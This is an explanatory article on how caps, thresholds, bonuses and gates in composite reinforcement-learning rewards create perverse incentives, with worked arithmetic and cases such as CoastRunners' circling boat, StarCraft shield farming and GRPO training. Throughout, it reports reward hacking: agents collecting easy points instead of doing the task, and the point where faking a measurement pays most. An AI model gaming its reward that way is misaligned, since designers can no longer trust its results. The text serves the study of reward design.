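# Perverse incentives at caps, thresholds and jumps in composite reward functions

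## Composite rewards and what optimizers do at their boundaries

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, the reward. The people who train an agent usually want several things from it at once. For example, a coding assistant should write programs that are correct and fast, and explain them briefly. A composite reward combines several such goals into a single score, usually by adding a term for each. Like the points systems of sports leagues, many composite rewards also include limits and special conditions, such as a maximum beyond which more of a good thing earns nothing, or a bonus for reaching a pass mark.

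Where such a rule changes, the value of a little more effort changes too, often by a lot. A sum of straight-line terms has its maximum at a corner or an edge, so a good optimizer, whether a training algorithm or a hockey coach, tends to end up there. Often the designer intended this, but sometimes the highest-reward action at the edge works against the purpose of the rule, which creates a perverse incentive. The wider term is reward hacking, which means raising the reward while doing worse on what the designer wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition.

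### How an agent learns from a score

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to put away a mug. The robot gets positive rewards for actions that bring the mug closer to the sink and a negative reward for breaking it. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less (G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …). The policy is the learned rule by which the agent chooses its actions, in practice a neural network that assigns a probability to every available action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a rollout can be one answer from the first token to the last. Language models often receive a single reward at the end of the rollout, in which case the return equals that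 reward.

Policy gradient methods improve the policy by adjusting the network's parameters, θ, in the direction that raises the expected return. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, works from samples. The trainer lets the policy produce a rollout, works out for each action the change in θ that would make that action more likely, and multiplies this change by the return that followed:

update = sum over the actions of G · ∇ log π(action | situation)

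Here π is the probability that the policy gave to the action. The update strongly increases the probability of actions in high-scoring rollouts. The formula uses the reward's value but not its derivative, so it still works when the reward has sudden steps. This is one reason designers put steps into rewards so freely.

Raw returns make for noisy updates. If every rollout scores between 90 and 100, all of them get pushed up, and the difference between good and bad nearly drowns. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, roughly the score one would expect on that task, which reduces the noise and leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. The remainder is the advantage. Older methods train a second large network to predict the baseline. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), now a common method for language models, does without it: the trainer samples a group of rollouts for the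 same prompt and compares each with the group's average,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs that failed, gives the smallest useful example. Four attempts at a math question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, and the update makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. It does so wholesale. As Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) show in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, filler included. (GRPO also "clips" how far one update can move a token's probability, typically to a band of about 20%. That is a limit on the update and has nothing to do with a limit on the reward.)

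If all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, whether the attempts were all right or all wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) concludes that a reward function that gives most of a group the same score shrinks that group's contribution to the update, "however many of those rollouts were wrong". Caps and pass marks produce equal scores by construction, so GRPO treats four answers that all exceed a cap as identical. It does the same with four answers that all miss a pass mark, if only passing answers are rewarded.

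Adding terms together also loses some information. Suppose a reward pays one point for each of two criteria, and a group has two rollouts. If one rollout meets both criteria and the other meets neither, the totals are 2 and 0, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If the better rollout meets only one criterion and the other still meets neither, the totals are 1 and 0, but the advantages are again +1 and −1. *GDPO* (2026) describes this loss and proposes normalizing each term separately before adding, which in this example makes the advantage for meeting both criteria twice as large as the advantage for meeting one.

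### The parts of a composite reward

In what follows, q is the quantity that a reward term measures: tests passed, points won, seconds saved.

| Part | Small formula | What happens at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at K | min(q, K) | Above K, more q earns nothing |
| Floor at L | max(q, L) | Below L, further failure costs nothing |
| Threshold at h | one rule for q < h, another for q ≥ h | The scoring rule changes |
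| Jump | 0 for q < h, f(q) for q ≥ h, with f(h) > 0 | The reward itself changes abruptly |
| Kink | min(q, K) at the point q = K | The slope drops from 1 to 0, the level stays the same |
| Bonus of B at h | + B if q ≥ h | The reward jumps up by B |
| Gate | g · A, with g = 1 if a condition holds and 0 if not | The other terms, A, pay nothing until the condition holds |

An auction shows how a jump attracts an optimizer. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) considers a bidder who values an item at v and faces one competing bid of h. Any bid a below h loses and earns 0. A bid of h or more wins (if ties go to the bidder) and earns v − a, so bidding above h only lowers the payoff. When v exceeds h, the best bid is therefore exactly h, though any bid even slightly lower earns nothing.

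Gates are the usual way to prevent compensation, in which an agent makes up for failure on one term of a plain sum by collecting points on the others. Verma trained a small search agent, a language model that looks things up and then answers, on such a sum. One term was F1, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. Others rewarded citing evidence and penalized wasteful searching. At training step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The agent was collecting points for citing evidence and avoiding wasteful searches, which was easier than answering correctly. Around step 1300, the run collapsed. Verma at first blamed answers being cut off and doubled the maximum length, but the run collapsed again.

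The repair was a gate on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (auxiliary terms), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The auxiliary terms contribute nothing at F1 = 0, 31% of their value at 0.5, and 73% at 1. Verma prefers this smooth gate to a hard one that switches from 0 to 1 because it keeps the reward differentiable and gives some credit to an answer that is almost right. Policy gradient training does not differentiate the reward, so only the credit for near misses matters much here. The smooth gate still allows good conduct to compensate for a less accurate answer. If the auxiliary terms can total as much as 1 before gating, an answer with F1 = 0.5 and perfect conduct receives 0.81, slightly more than an answer with F1 = 0.8 and no credit for conduct. Verma also points out that gating fails on tasks so hard that nearly every answer is wrong, because the gate stays closed and the auxiliary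 terms provide no training signal.

It is a little unclear from Verma's record how much the gate achieved. In the later comparison of reward designs, the run without a gate declined but did not collapse, while the run on F1 alone collapsed and filled up with pointless searches. This supports gating as an improvement and also suggests that the auxiliary terms helped.

### A worked example

Take a reward with a cap, a bonus and a cost. The agent chooses an amount of work q between 0 and 10. Each unit earns one point up to a cap of 8, reaching 6 earns a bonus of 3, and each unit costs c:

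R(q) = min(q, 8) + 3 (if q ≥ 6) − c·q

The thresholds cut this into three stretches:

- For q below 6, R = (1 − c)q.
- For q from 6 to 8, R = (1 − c)q + 3.
- For q above 8, R = 11 − c·q.

For any positive c, the agent never does more than 8 units, because work above the cap only lowers its net reward. If c is below 1, each unit up to the cap raises the net reward, so the agent does 8. If c is above 1, each unit lowers the net reward apart from the bonus, so the bonus is the only reason to work. The agent needs at least 6 units to get it, and doing exactly 6 gives a net reward of 6(1 − c) + 3 = 9 − 6c. This beats the zero for doing nothing as long as c is below 1.5. Above that, the best q is 0.

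| Cost c | R(0) | R(5.9) | R(6) | R(8) | R(10) | Best q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.95 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.59 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 1.1 | 0 | −0.59 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 6 |
| 1.4 | 0 | −2.36 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −3.0 | 6 |
| 1.6 | 0 | −3.54 | −0.6 | −1.8 | −5.0 | 0 |

Whatever the cost, the agent does 8, 6 or 0 units of work, except at c = 1, where everything from 6 to 8 ties. At c = 1.5, 0 ties with 6. Changing the cost affects behaviour only at these two borders, where a tiny increase cuts the work from 8 units to 6 or from 6 to 0. A designer who sets c at 1.45 and has underestimated the true cost by five percent will get no work instead of the expected 6 units. The best available score barely changes at that border, falling from 0.06 at c = 1.49 to 0 at c = 1.51.

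Without the bonus, the agent does 8 units when c is below 1 and none when c is above 1. The bonus therefore makes the agent work when c is between 1 and 1.5, but only enough to reach the pass mark. Without the cap, the agent does 10 units when c is below 1, and removing the cap changes nothing at higher values of c.

The rule works if the designer wants at least 6 units and is happy with 6. It creates a perverse incentive when q is a measurement that the agent can influence without honest work. At c = 0.5, going from 5.0 to 5.1 earns 0.05 points, while going from 5.9 to 6.0 earns 3.05, or 61 times as much. An agent that can fake a tenth of a unit therefore gains the most by faking the step from 5.9 to 6.0.

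### Caution near a cap, gambling below a bonus

Policy gradient training raises the average reward and does not separately reward or penalize risk. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but in a large group this changes the size of the update and not its direction. An agent "prefers" a gamble only in the sense that the gamble has the higher average reward. Any attitude to risk must come from the shape of the reward, and caps and bonuses bend that shape in opposite directions.

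If the reward is just a quality score capped at 8, an agent that maximizes expected reward will choose a certain score of 8 over a coin toss between 6 and 12. The toss has the higher average quality, 9 against 8, but the cap turns the 12 into an 8, so the expected reward is only (6 + 8) / 2 = 7. The agent avoids risk near the cap because scores above it add no reward, while scores below it still reduce the reward.

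A bonus has the opposite effect on an agent just below the threshold. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain score of 5 and a gamble with a 30% chance of 6 and a 70% chance of 0. The gamble's average quality is only 1.8. If reaching 6 also earns a bonus of B, the gamble's average reward is 0.3 × (6 + B), which exceeds 5 once B is greater than about 10.7. With a bonus that large, the agent will give up 3.2 points of average quality for a chance at it.

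A bonus far smaller than 10.7 on a score of 6 can also make the agent gamble when it should not, but only at better odds. With a bonus of B, the reward favors gambling whenever the agent's chance of reaching 6 is above 5 / (6 + B). At exactly that probability, called the indifference point, the reward values both choices equally. The indifference point is 83% without a bonus and 56% with the bonus of 3 from the worked example, so that bonus causes the mistake whenever the agent's chance is between 56% and 83%.

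The same bonus makes the agent risk-averse once it is past the threshold. A certain quality of 6 plus the bonus of 3 gives a reward of 9. A coin toss between qualities of 5 and 9 has a higher average quality, 7, but its average reward is (5 + 12) / 2 = 8.5, because the agent misses the bonus half the time.

Floors also encourage gambling, but for a different reason, which is that they limit how much a bad outcome can lower the reward. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of −1 and a coin toss between +2 and −10. The toss averages −4, so a sensible designer would want the agent to take the −1. With a floor at −2, however, the toss averages (2 − 2) / 2 = 0, and the agent prefers it. This is a problem for a designer who sets a floor under a penalty for harm, because the agent has the most reason to take large risks when things are already going badly.

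### Jumps in the reward and jumps in behaviour

In the worked example, the reward jumps at q = 6 and the best q jumps at c = 1.5. Either kind of jump can occur without the other. At c = 0.5, the bonus still makes the reward jump, but the agent chooses q = 8 with or without the bonus. Conversely, if the reward is just (1 − c)q, with no cap, bonus or threshold, and q is a whole number from 0 to 10, the best q drops from 10 to 0 as c rises past 1.

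*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a general result about jumps in behaviour. It applies to decision problems in which the possible situations and actions form compact spaces (any finite set qualifies), the reward and the probabilities of what happens next vary continuously with situation and action, and the discount factor γ is below 1. Under these conditions, if the reward changes by at most ε for every situation and action, the value of acting optimally changes by at most ε / (1 − γ) in any situation.

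The optimal policy, however, can change abruptly when the reward changes slightly. It changes continuously if every situation has exactly one best action, both for the given reward and for all rewards close to it. It does not if a finite number of actions, at least two, tie for best in some situation. Xu shows that for any ε > 0, changing the reward by at most ε can make any chosen one of the tied actions strictly best, so an optimal agent that had been doing something else must switch. Splitting the choice evenly among m tied actions does not prevent the jump, because the switch still moves (m − 1)/m of the probability, which is at least half. In the stripped-down example, eleven values of q tie at c = 1, so the slightest change in cost moves ten elevenths of the probability.

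When the large terms of a composite reward are tied, the small ones determine which behavior is optimal. Xu's example is a language model that can give a correct answer either as free text or as a structured data record. If the reward counts only correctness, both formats are optimal. Adding a tiny bonus for the record makes it the only optimal format, and the model may switch to it abruptly when the designer expected only a slight shift.

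For language models, the theorem's condition that the reward be continuous doesn't rule out any reward function, including those with bonuses and pass marks. The possible texts up to a given length form a finite set, and, as Xu notes, every function on a finite set is continuous in the technical sense. A reward that jumps by 3 when the sixth test passes therefore satisfies the condition as well as one that rises evenly.

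Xu also proves that entropy regularization, an extra reward for keeping the policy random, restores continuity but makes behaviour more random. If the agent in the worked example has only the options 0 and 6 and an entropy bonus of weight 1, it chooses 6 with a probability of 51.5% at c = 1.49 and 48.5% at c = 1.51. Its behaviour no longer jumps between these two values of c, but it does the work only about half the time.

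These results concern optimal policies, and a real training run stops well short of the optimum. The theorem therefore shows that a small change to a reward can flip behaviour, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular run will flip. Nor does it establish that training finds the optimum. A learner can miss even a unique and perfectly desirable optimum, as the bidders of Kumar and colleagues do when an update carries them over the edge into the region where every bid yields a payoff of zero. A better learner would fix this failure, but it would make a perverse incentive worse.

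### Why designers use caps and thresholds

For tasks without a mechanical check, designers often use a reward model, a neural network that predicts how good people would find an answer. Some of the differences between its scores are noise. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019 and scored several answers with a popular reward model. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, got −1.3. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles and is an equally correct answer, got −19.3, lower than the −18.8 for Jack Sock, who won nothing that year. Training on such scores rewards the policy for differences that don't reflect the quality of its answers.

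Their remedy is to add steps to the reward deliberately. They estimate how uncertain each score is, group answers whose scores probably do not differ meaningfully, and give everyone in a group the same whole number. In one experiment they built a flawed reward model, with 80% of its training examples about following instructions and 20% favouring hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores hedged increasingly and got worse at the task; the stepped scores curbed this. With four existing reward models, stepped scores improved results by more than a standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and worsened none by that much, although all the comparisons started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Clipping the extreme scores was less dependable, as it did well when hedging made up 10% of the examples but failed badly at 20%.

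Steps in a reward can also make learning faster. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026) reports that, for controlling particle beams at CERN, training converged sooner with a reward that had several thresholds than with comparable smooth rewards. The agent receives a penalty at every time step, which is fixed within each band of distance from the target and smaller in closer bands. Reaching the target earns +100 and ends the attempt. The agent can therefore improve its score only by taking a shorter route to the target, and gains nothing by hovering nearby. However, the designers had to tune the thresholds and reward values by trial and error.

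Caps have also been proposed for safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research problems, briefly proposes "reward capping". It suggests that "simply capping the maximum possible reward may be an effective solution" in some cases, because a cap removes the appeal of extreme strategies with a low probability of a huge payoff. The arithmetic is the same as for the coin toss above. A 1% chance of 1,000 points is worth 10 on average and beats a sure 8, but under a cap of 8 it is worth 0.08.

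The paper that proposes capping rewards also describes the limits of doing so. If a cleaning robot is rewarded for not seeing any mess, a cap doesn't stop it from closing its eyes, since it can collect the full capped reward that way. The cap may also need to apply to the total reward, not just the reward per time step. The same paper describes a robot that makes messes in order to clean them up, and such a robot can keep accumulating reward without exceeding a per-step cap.

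Later experiments support the basic idea, at least for reward models. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that a lower ceiling on the reward reduced hacking and made training more stable. Reward curves that rose quickly at first and then levelled off gradually towards the ceiling worked best, while one that started slowly and then saturated abruptly led to hacking later in training.

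A threshold can do harm even when nobody games it, because the agent gains nothing by improving once it has passed. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this effect on a task in which a model draws a box around an object in a photograph. The natural score is the overlap between the drawn box and the true one, from 0 to 1. Some models were trained directly on that score, and others on a pass mark of 0.5 or 0.75. When an overlap of 0.5 counted as success, all of them succeeded on about 78% of the images. When the test required more overlap than a model's own pass mark, that model did worse than those trained on the full score, and more rollouts per image did not close the gap. The models trained on the full score also used a different training algorithm, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the threshold, but the pattern is what one would expect when a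 box that barely passes earns the same reward as one that fits exactly.

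## Points for partial progress in games and robot simulations

Some goals are so remote that an untrained agent almost never reaches them by chance. In the dungeon game NetHack, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze and carry it back to the surface. An agent rewarded only for doing this gets zero in practically every rollout and has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add shaping rewards, which are extra points for intermediate steps, or train on the game's own score. Either way, the agent can earn points without getting closer to the goal. Dharna and colleagues recount that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters.

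### A boat race scored by targets

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on this score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets on every lap, arriving just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

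The boat learned to circle because of the course layout as much as the scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues think it would probably not have done so if the targets had been elsewhere or there had been no lagoon. A designer who reads only the list of point values will miss this, because the list doesn't show which points an agent can collect twice.

OpenAI did not report a fix. It suggested having the agent imitate human players, letting people rate its attempts, or training it on many similar games so that it learns what racing games usually reward. A bonus for finishing is harder to get right than it looks. Suppose a lap of the lagoon earns 30 points and there is time for 100 laps, for a total of 3,000 points. With a bonus of 2,000, the boat would stay in the lagoon unless the rest of the course offered another 1,000 points. With a bonus of 5,000, it would finish, but only at the last moment,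 after as many laps as it could fit in. To make it finish sooner, the bonus would also have to shrink with time.

### Enemy shields in StarCraft II

A team of agents found a similar source of repeated reward in a research benchmark. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) uses small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II to test cooperation. Each unit on the learning side has its own agent, which sees only the unit's surroundings, while the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The benchmark measures the share of battles won. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

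The default reward has three terms, which *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out as a sum:

R = damage to enemy units + 10 · (enemy units killed) + 200 · (1 if the battle is won, else 0)

Researchers still train on it. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same three terms and the same weights.

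Some enemies are Protoss, a race whose units have shields. An attacker has to remove the shield before it can hurt the unit, and the shield grows back if the unit takes no damage for a while. The damage term counted shield points as well as health. According to an account Mikayel Samvelyan wrote for Dharna and colleagues, the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed and to repeatedly let the shields recover and shoot them down.

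Suppose the team faces a single enemy with 100 health points and 50 shield points. Killing it without delay earns 360 points: 150 for damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for the win. Once the shield is down, finishing the battle earns the remaining 310. But each time the team lets the shield recharge and shoots it down again, it earns another 50, so seven rounds earn 350. The team can also collect both rewards by repeating the cycle until shortly before the time limit and then winning, though it risks running out of time.

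Dharna and colleagues report that the designers patched the exploit, but do not say how. Some reward for regenerated shields evidently remained. The benchmark scales its rewards so that a rollout should earn at most 20 points, but *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the benchmark, warns that regeneration can push the total higher.

*UneVEn* (2020) describes a flaw in the default reward. To keep the reward from going negative when enemy shields grow back, the program takes the absolute value of the change in enemy health and shields (plus any points for kills). If a shield recovers 5 points while nobody shoots, the team earns 5 points, the same as for doing 5 points of damage. *UneVEn* compared this default with a version that keeps the sign. Two standard learning methods performed about the same with either version on most maps, but on some they did better with the signed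 version, even when neither version penalized the team for its own losses. The suggested explanation is that agents were earning rewards for letting enemies heal. This is plausible, but the comparison did not test it directly.

The benchmark also offers a reward without shaping, +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat. This removes the shield cycle, but in the first experiments without shaping the agents found another way to avoid the task. According to Jakob Foerster, one of the designers, the agents left the area in which the training software controlled them, and StarCraft's built-in program then took over their units and fought fairly well. The designers changed the boundary of that area and not the reward formula, which was sound.

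### Shaping rewards that cancel around a loop

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which shaping rewards avoid this problem.

The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher for situations closer to the goal. On top of the main reward, a step from s to s′ then earns

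F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting (γ = 1), a step forward earns the difference in potential and the step back costs the same amount. Around a loop through three situations, everything cancels:

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₃)] = 0

In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) gives a small version of the bicycle problem. Every move loses 1 point and the goal is worth 100. With a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, going one step forward and one step back earns (3 − 1) − 1 = 1 point, so an agent with unlimited time scores more by shuttling back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the step back also carries a penalty of 3, the round trip earns (3 − 1) + (−3 − 1) = −2, the same as with no shaping.

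For the shielded enemy, a natural potential is the negative of its remaining health plus shield points. It starts at −150 and reaches 0 when the enemy dies. The table shows one cycle under three versions of the damage term and leaves out the points for the kill and the win.

| Event | Φ before → after | Damage only | Absolute value | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team removes the shield | −150 → −100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
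| Shield grows back | −100 → −150 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Team removes it again | −150 → −100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Team kills the unit | −100 → 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | | 200 | 250 | 150 |
| Gain from each extra cycle | | 50 | 100 | 0 |

With discounting, the formula can give a team points for waiting, but waiting doesn't raise the team's total. At γ = 0.99, a team that waits one step while the potential is −100 earns 0.99 · (−100) + 100 = 1 point. Waiting also delays the 100 points for finishing off the unit, which are then worth only 99, so the total is 100 either way.

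The proof rests on the same cancellation. Potential-based shaping lowers the value of every action available in situation s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions and the optimal policy do not change. The value of any policy shifts by this same amount, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the shaping is nearly optimal without it. The potential can be anything, but a good one speeds up learning. The ideal potential would be the value of acting optimally from each situation, which nobody knows in advance. Ng, Harada and Russell used rough estimates of it in their experiments, such as the distance to the goal on a grid, and learning time fell substantially.

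Without discounting, all endings must have the same potential, by convention 0. If the team loses while the enemy still has 100 health points, the final step from −100 to 0 gives the team 100 points for losing. These points are needed to bring the shaping total to 150 in every rollout, win or lose, so that only the main reward can make one strategy better than another.

Leaving out the last payment can change the optimal policy. Suppose the main reward is only 200 for a win, and the team has two plans. The cautious plan always leaves the enemy with 10 points and never wins. The bold plan wins 35% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. Without the final payment, the cautious plan earns 140 and the bold plan earns 0.35 · (150 + 200) = 122.5. With it, the cautious plan earns 150 and the bold plan earns 220.

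Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that a shaping reward of any other form may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows enough about the task to rule this out. Such a reward can still be harmless in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later characterized all the changes to a reward that leave a given task's optimal policies unchanged.

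The theorem ensures that potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal under the main reward, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the main reward. OpenAI trained its CoastRunners agent on the score alone, with no separate reward for finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) presents the game's targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, which is a fair description of the game as people understand it, but in OpenAI's setup a better shaping term would have had no finishing reward to protect. Adding a potential-based term to the score would have left circling as the better strategy. Such a term also wouldn't have kept the StarCraft agents inside the boundary, since their wins counted under the main reward.

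### A robot arm and a brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. A rollout lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, and the reward at each step depended on the arm's progress: 0.125 with its fingers around the first brick, 0.25 with that brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 with the bricks stacked.

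The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for stacking. With the 0.25 for lifting added, it learned to grasp, but slowly. Rewarding it for reaching the brick sped this up, but the arm still learned nothing beyond grasping. It learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as it brought the brick closer to its place.

Popov and colleagues ran into several failures while designing these terms. The height condition was meant to be satisfied only while the arm was holding the brick, but one version measured height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. Flipping a brick can raise a point on its underside without lifting the whole brick. The paper doesn't describe the fix. Measuring the height of the brick's lowest point would work, because that height increases only when the whole brick rises.

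The same mistake would have been less serious in a potential. The agent would have earned points only once for flipping the brick, instead of at every step, and would have lost them at the end of the rollout. The wrong reference point could have slowed learning, but stacking would have remained optimal.

In another failure, the arm did not stack the brick because the reward for holding it ended before the reward for stacking began. Such a gap can stop an arm from learning to stack. In a hypothetical example with 100 steps left, holding the brick earns 25 points, while a successful attempt to stack it takes 10 unrewarded steps and then earns 90. A skilled arm should try. But if a failed attempt loses the brick for good, trying has a higher expected reward than holding only when the chance of success is above 25/90, or about 28%. An arm that has just learned to grasp is unlikely to succeed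 that often, and it has to make attempts to improve.

Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without the intermediate points. They started rollouts at random moments along a successful attempt, sometimes with the brick already in the gripper or nearly in place. The arm then learned the full task from the reward for stacking alone, within a million steps. However, they needed a trained controller to supply the successful attempts.

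### Animated flowers in Pokémon Red

An agent playing the video game Pokémon Red may take tens of thousands of actions before it wins a major battle, so Whidden (2024) gave it points for seeing new things. As Whidden explains in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, the program compared the current screen at every step with shrunken copies of screens the agent had already seen. If none was within a set distance, the agent received a reward and the program stored the new screen.

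At first this worked, and the agent soon left the room where the game begins. Outdoors, it got stuck in a part of the first town where the water and flowers are animated and people walk about. Together, these movements kept producing screens that differed enough from the stored ones to count as new. Ten elements that each move independently through four positions can produce about a million different screens (4¹⁰). The reward was all-or-nothing, so a screen that barely passed the threshold because the flowers had moved earned the same reward as the first sight of another town.

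Whidden raised the threshold so that the animations no longer counted as new, and the agent explored the rest of the map. This fix works only if the animations change the screen less than moving to a new place does. In a game with flashing lights and long, similar corridors, no threshold would separate the two, and a high one would leave real exploration unrewarded. Potential-based shaping can't readily replace the novelty reward, because a potential depends on the game's current state, while novelty depends on what the agent has seen before.

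*PokeRL* (2026) presents a training environment for Pokémon Red with measures against endless loops and mindless button pressing. Agents trained in it learned to leave the house, explore the first town and win the first battle.

### Clipped scores in Atari games

In all these cases the agent could collect small rewards too easily. The best-known cap in early deep reinforcement learning had a different effect, which was to make large rewards too small. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN (deep Q-network) learned to play dozens of Atari games with a single set of training settings. Points in these games range from single digits to thousands, and larger rewards produce larger updates to the network, so no one setting suited them all. DQN therefore clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1:

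clipped reward = max(−1, min(reward, 1))

According to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016), the effects of clipping rewards depend on the game. Points in Pong are always worth 1 or −1, so clipping changes nothing. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600, but clipping makes each worth 1, so the agent maximizes how often it scores instead of how much. A route with two pellets then earns a reward of 2 and a route with one ghost earns 1, although the game scores them 50 and up to 1,600.

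Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with Pop-Art, a method that leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the values the network learns to predict. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of those values and trains the network on (value − μ) / σ. Without a correction, each change in μ or σ would also change the network's earlier predictions. If σ rose from 10 to 100 with μ at 0, an output of 5 that used to stand for 50 points would now stand for 500. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer at the same time, in this case dividing its weights by ten, so that every prediction in points stays the same.

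Clipping rewards made a single setting workable across games. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical update size in each of 57 games. Across the middle 95% of games, these sizes differed by a factor of more than a million with raw rewards, nearly ten thousand with clipping, and less than a hundred with Pop-Art.

Pop-Art scored at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. The median improvement was only 0.4%, but the mean was 34% because scores in a few games rose enormously. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned to hunt ghosts. Scores fell in other games. In Time Pilot, the agent with the true rewards went straight for the valuable mothership and moved on to the next level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved. The clipped agent played more safely and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the discount factor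 of 0.99 per step makes both agents look only a dozen or so seconds ahead. Clipping had been compensating for this second flaw in the set-up.

*Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out that many Atari games reward steady scoring anyway, which also helped clipping work. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats clipping as one of several ways designers train agents on an easier objective than the one used to evaluate them.

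Pop-Art was most useful when one network had to learn all the games at once. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent using Pop-Art reached a median of 110% of human performance across the 57 games with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped rewards. A similar agent without Pop-Art reached about 60% with clipped rewards and close to 0% with unclipped rewards.

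Another method soon overtook Pop-Art for training on unclipped Atari scores. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), large agents such as Agent57 instead learn values compressed by a fixed function. The function shrinks large values much more than small ones but preserves their order, so eating a ghost still counts for more than eating a pellet.

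## Learning that fails at a cap and at a threshold

The boat in CoastRunners circled its lagoon because circling scored more than racing. An agent can also end up useless even when the wanted behaviour scores highest, because training never finds it. To tell the two cases apart, one has to calculate what the wanted behaviour would have scored and compare it with the agent's score. If the agent scored higher, the reward has a bad optimum, and a better learner would make things worse. If the agent scored lower, training failed to find the wanted behaviour.

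### A capped reward and a reset button

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) makes this comparison in small grid worlds, for a reward with a built-in cap. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Solving the task at step t of a possible T earns 1 − 0.9·t/T, so a quick solution earns nearly 1. Failure earns 0.

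Untrained agents rarely get that far, so Metoyer added a shaping reward modelled on hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new things, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number h between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount g at every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up the key or opening the door takes the matching need to zero. Each step earns the resulting fall in the "drive" D:

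D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

reward = D before the step − D after it

The drive starts at 3 · 0.5² = 0.75, and no behaviour can earn more than that in total, because the terms in the middle cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T−1 − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75

With discounting, the total still cannot exceed 0.75. The formula is close to the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell, with −D as the potential, but it leaves out the discount factor and the final reward, so their guarantee does not apply.

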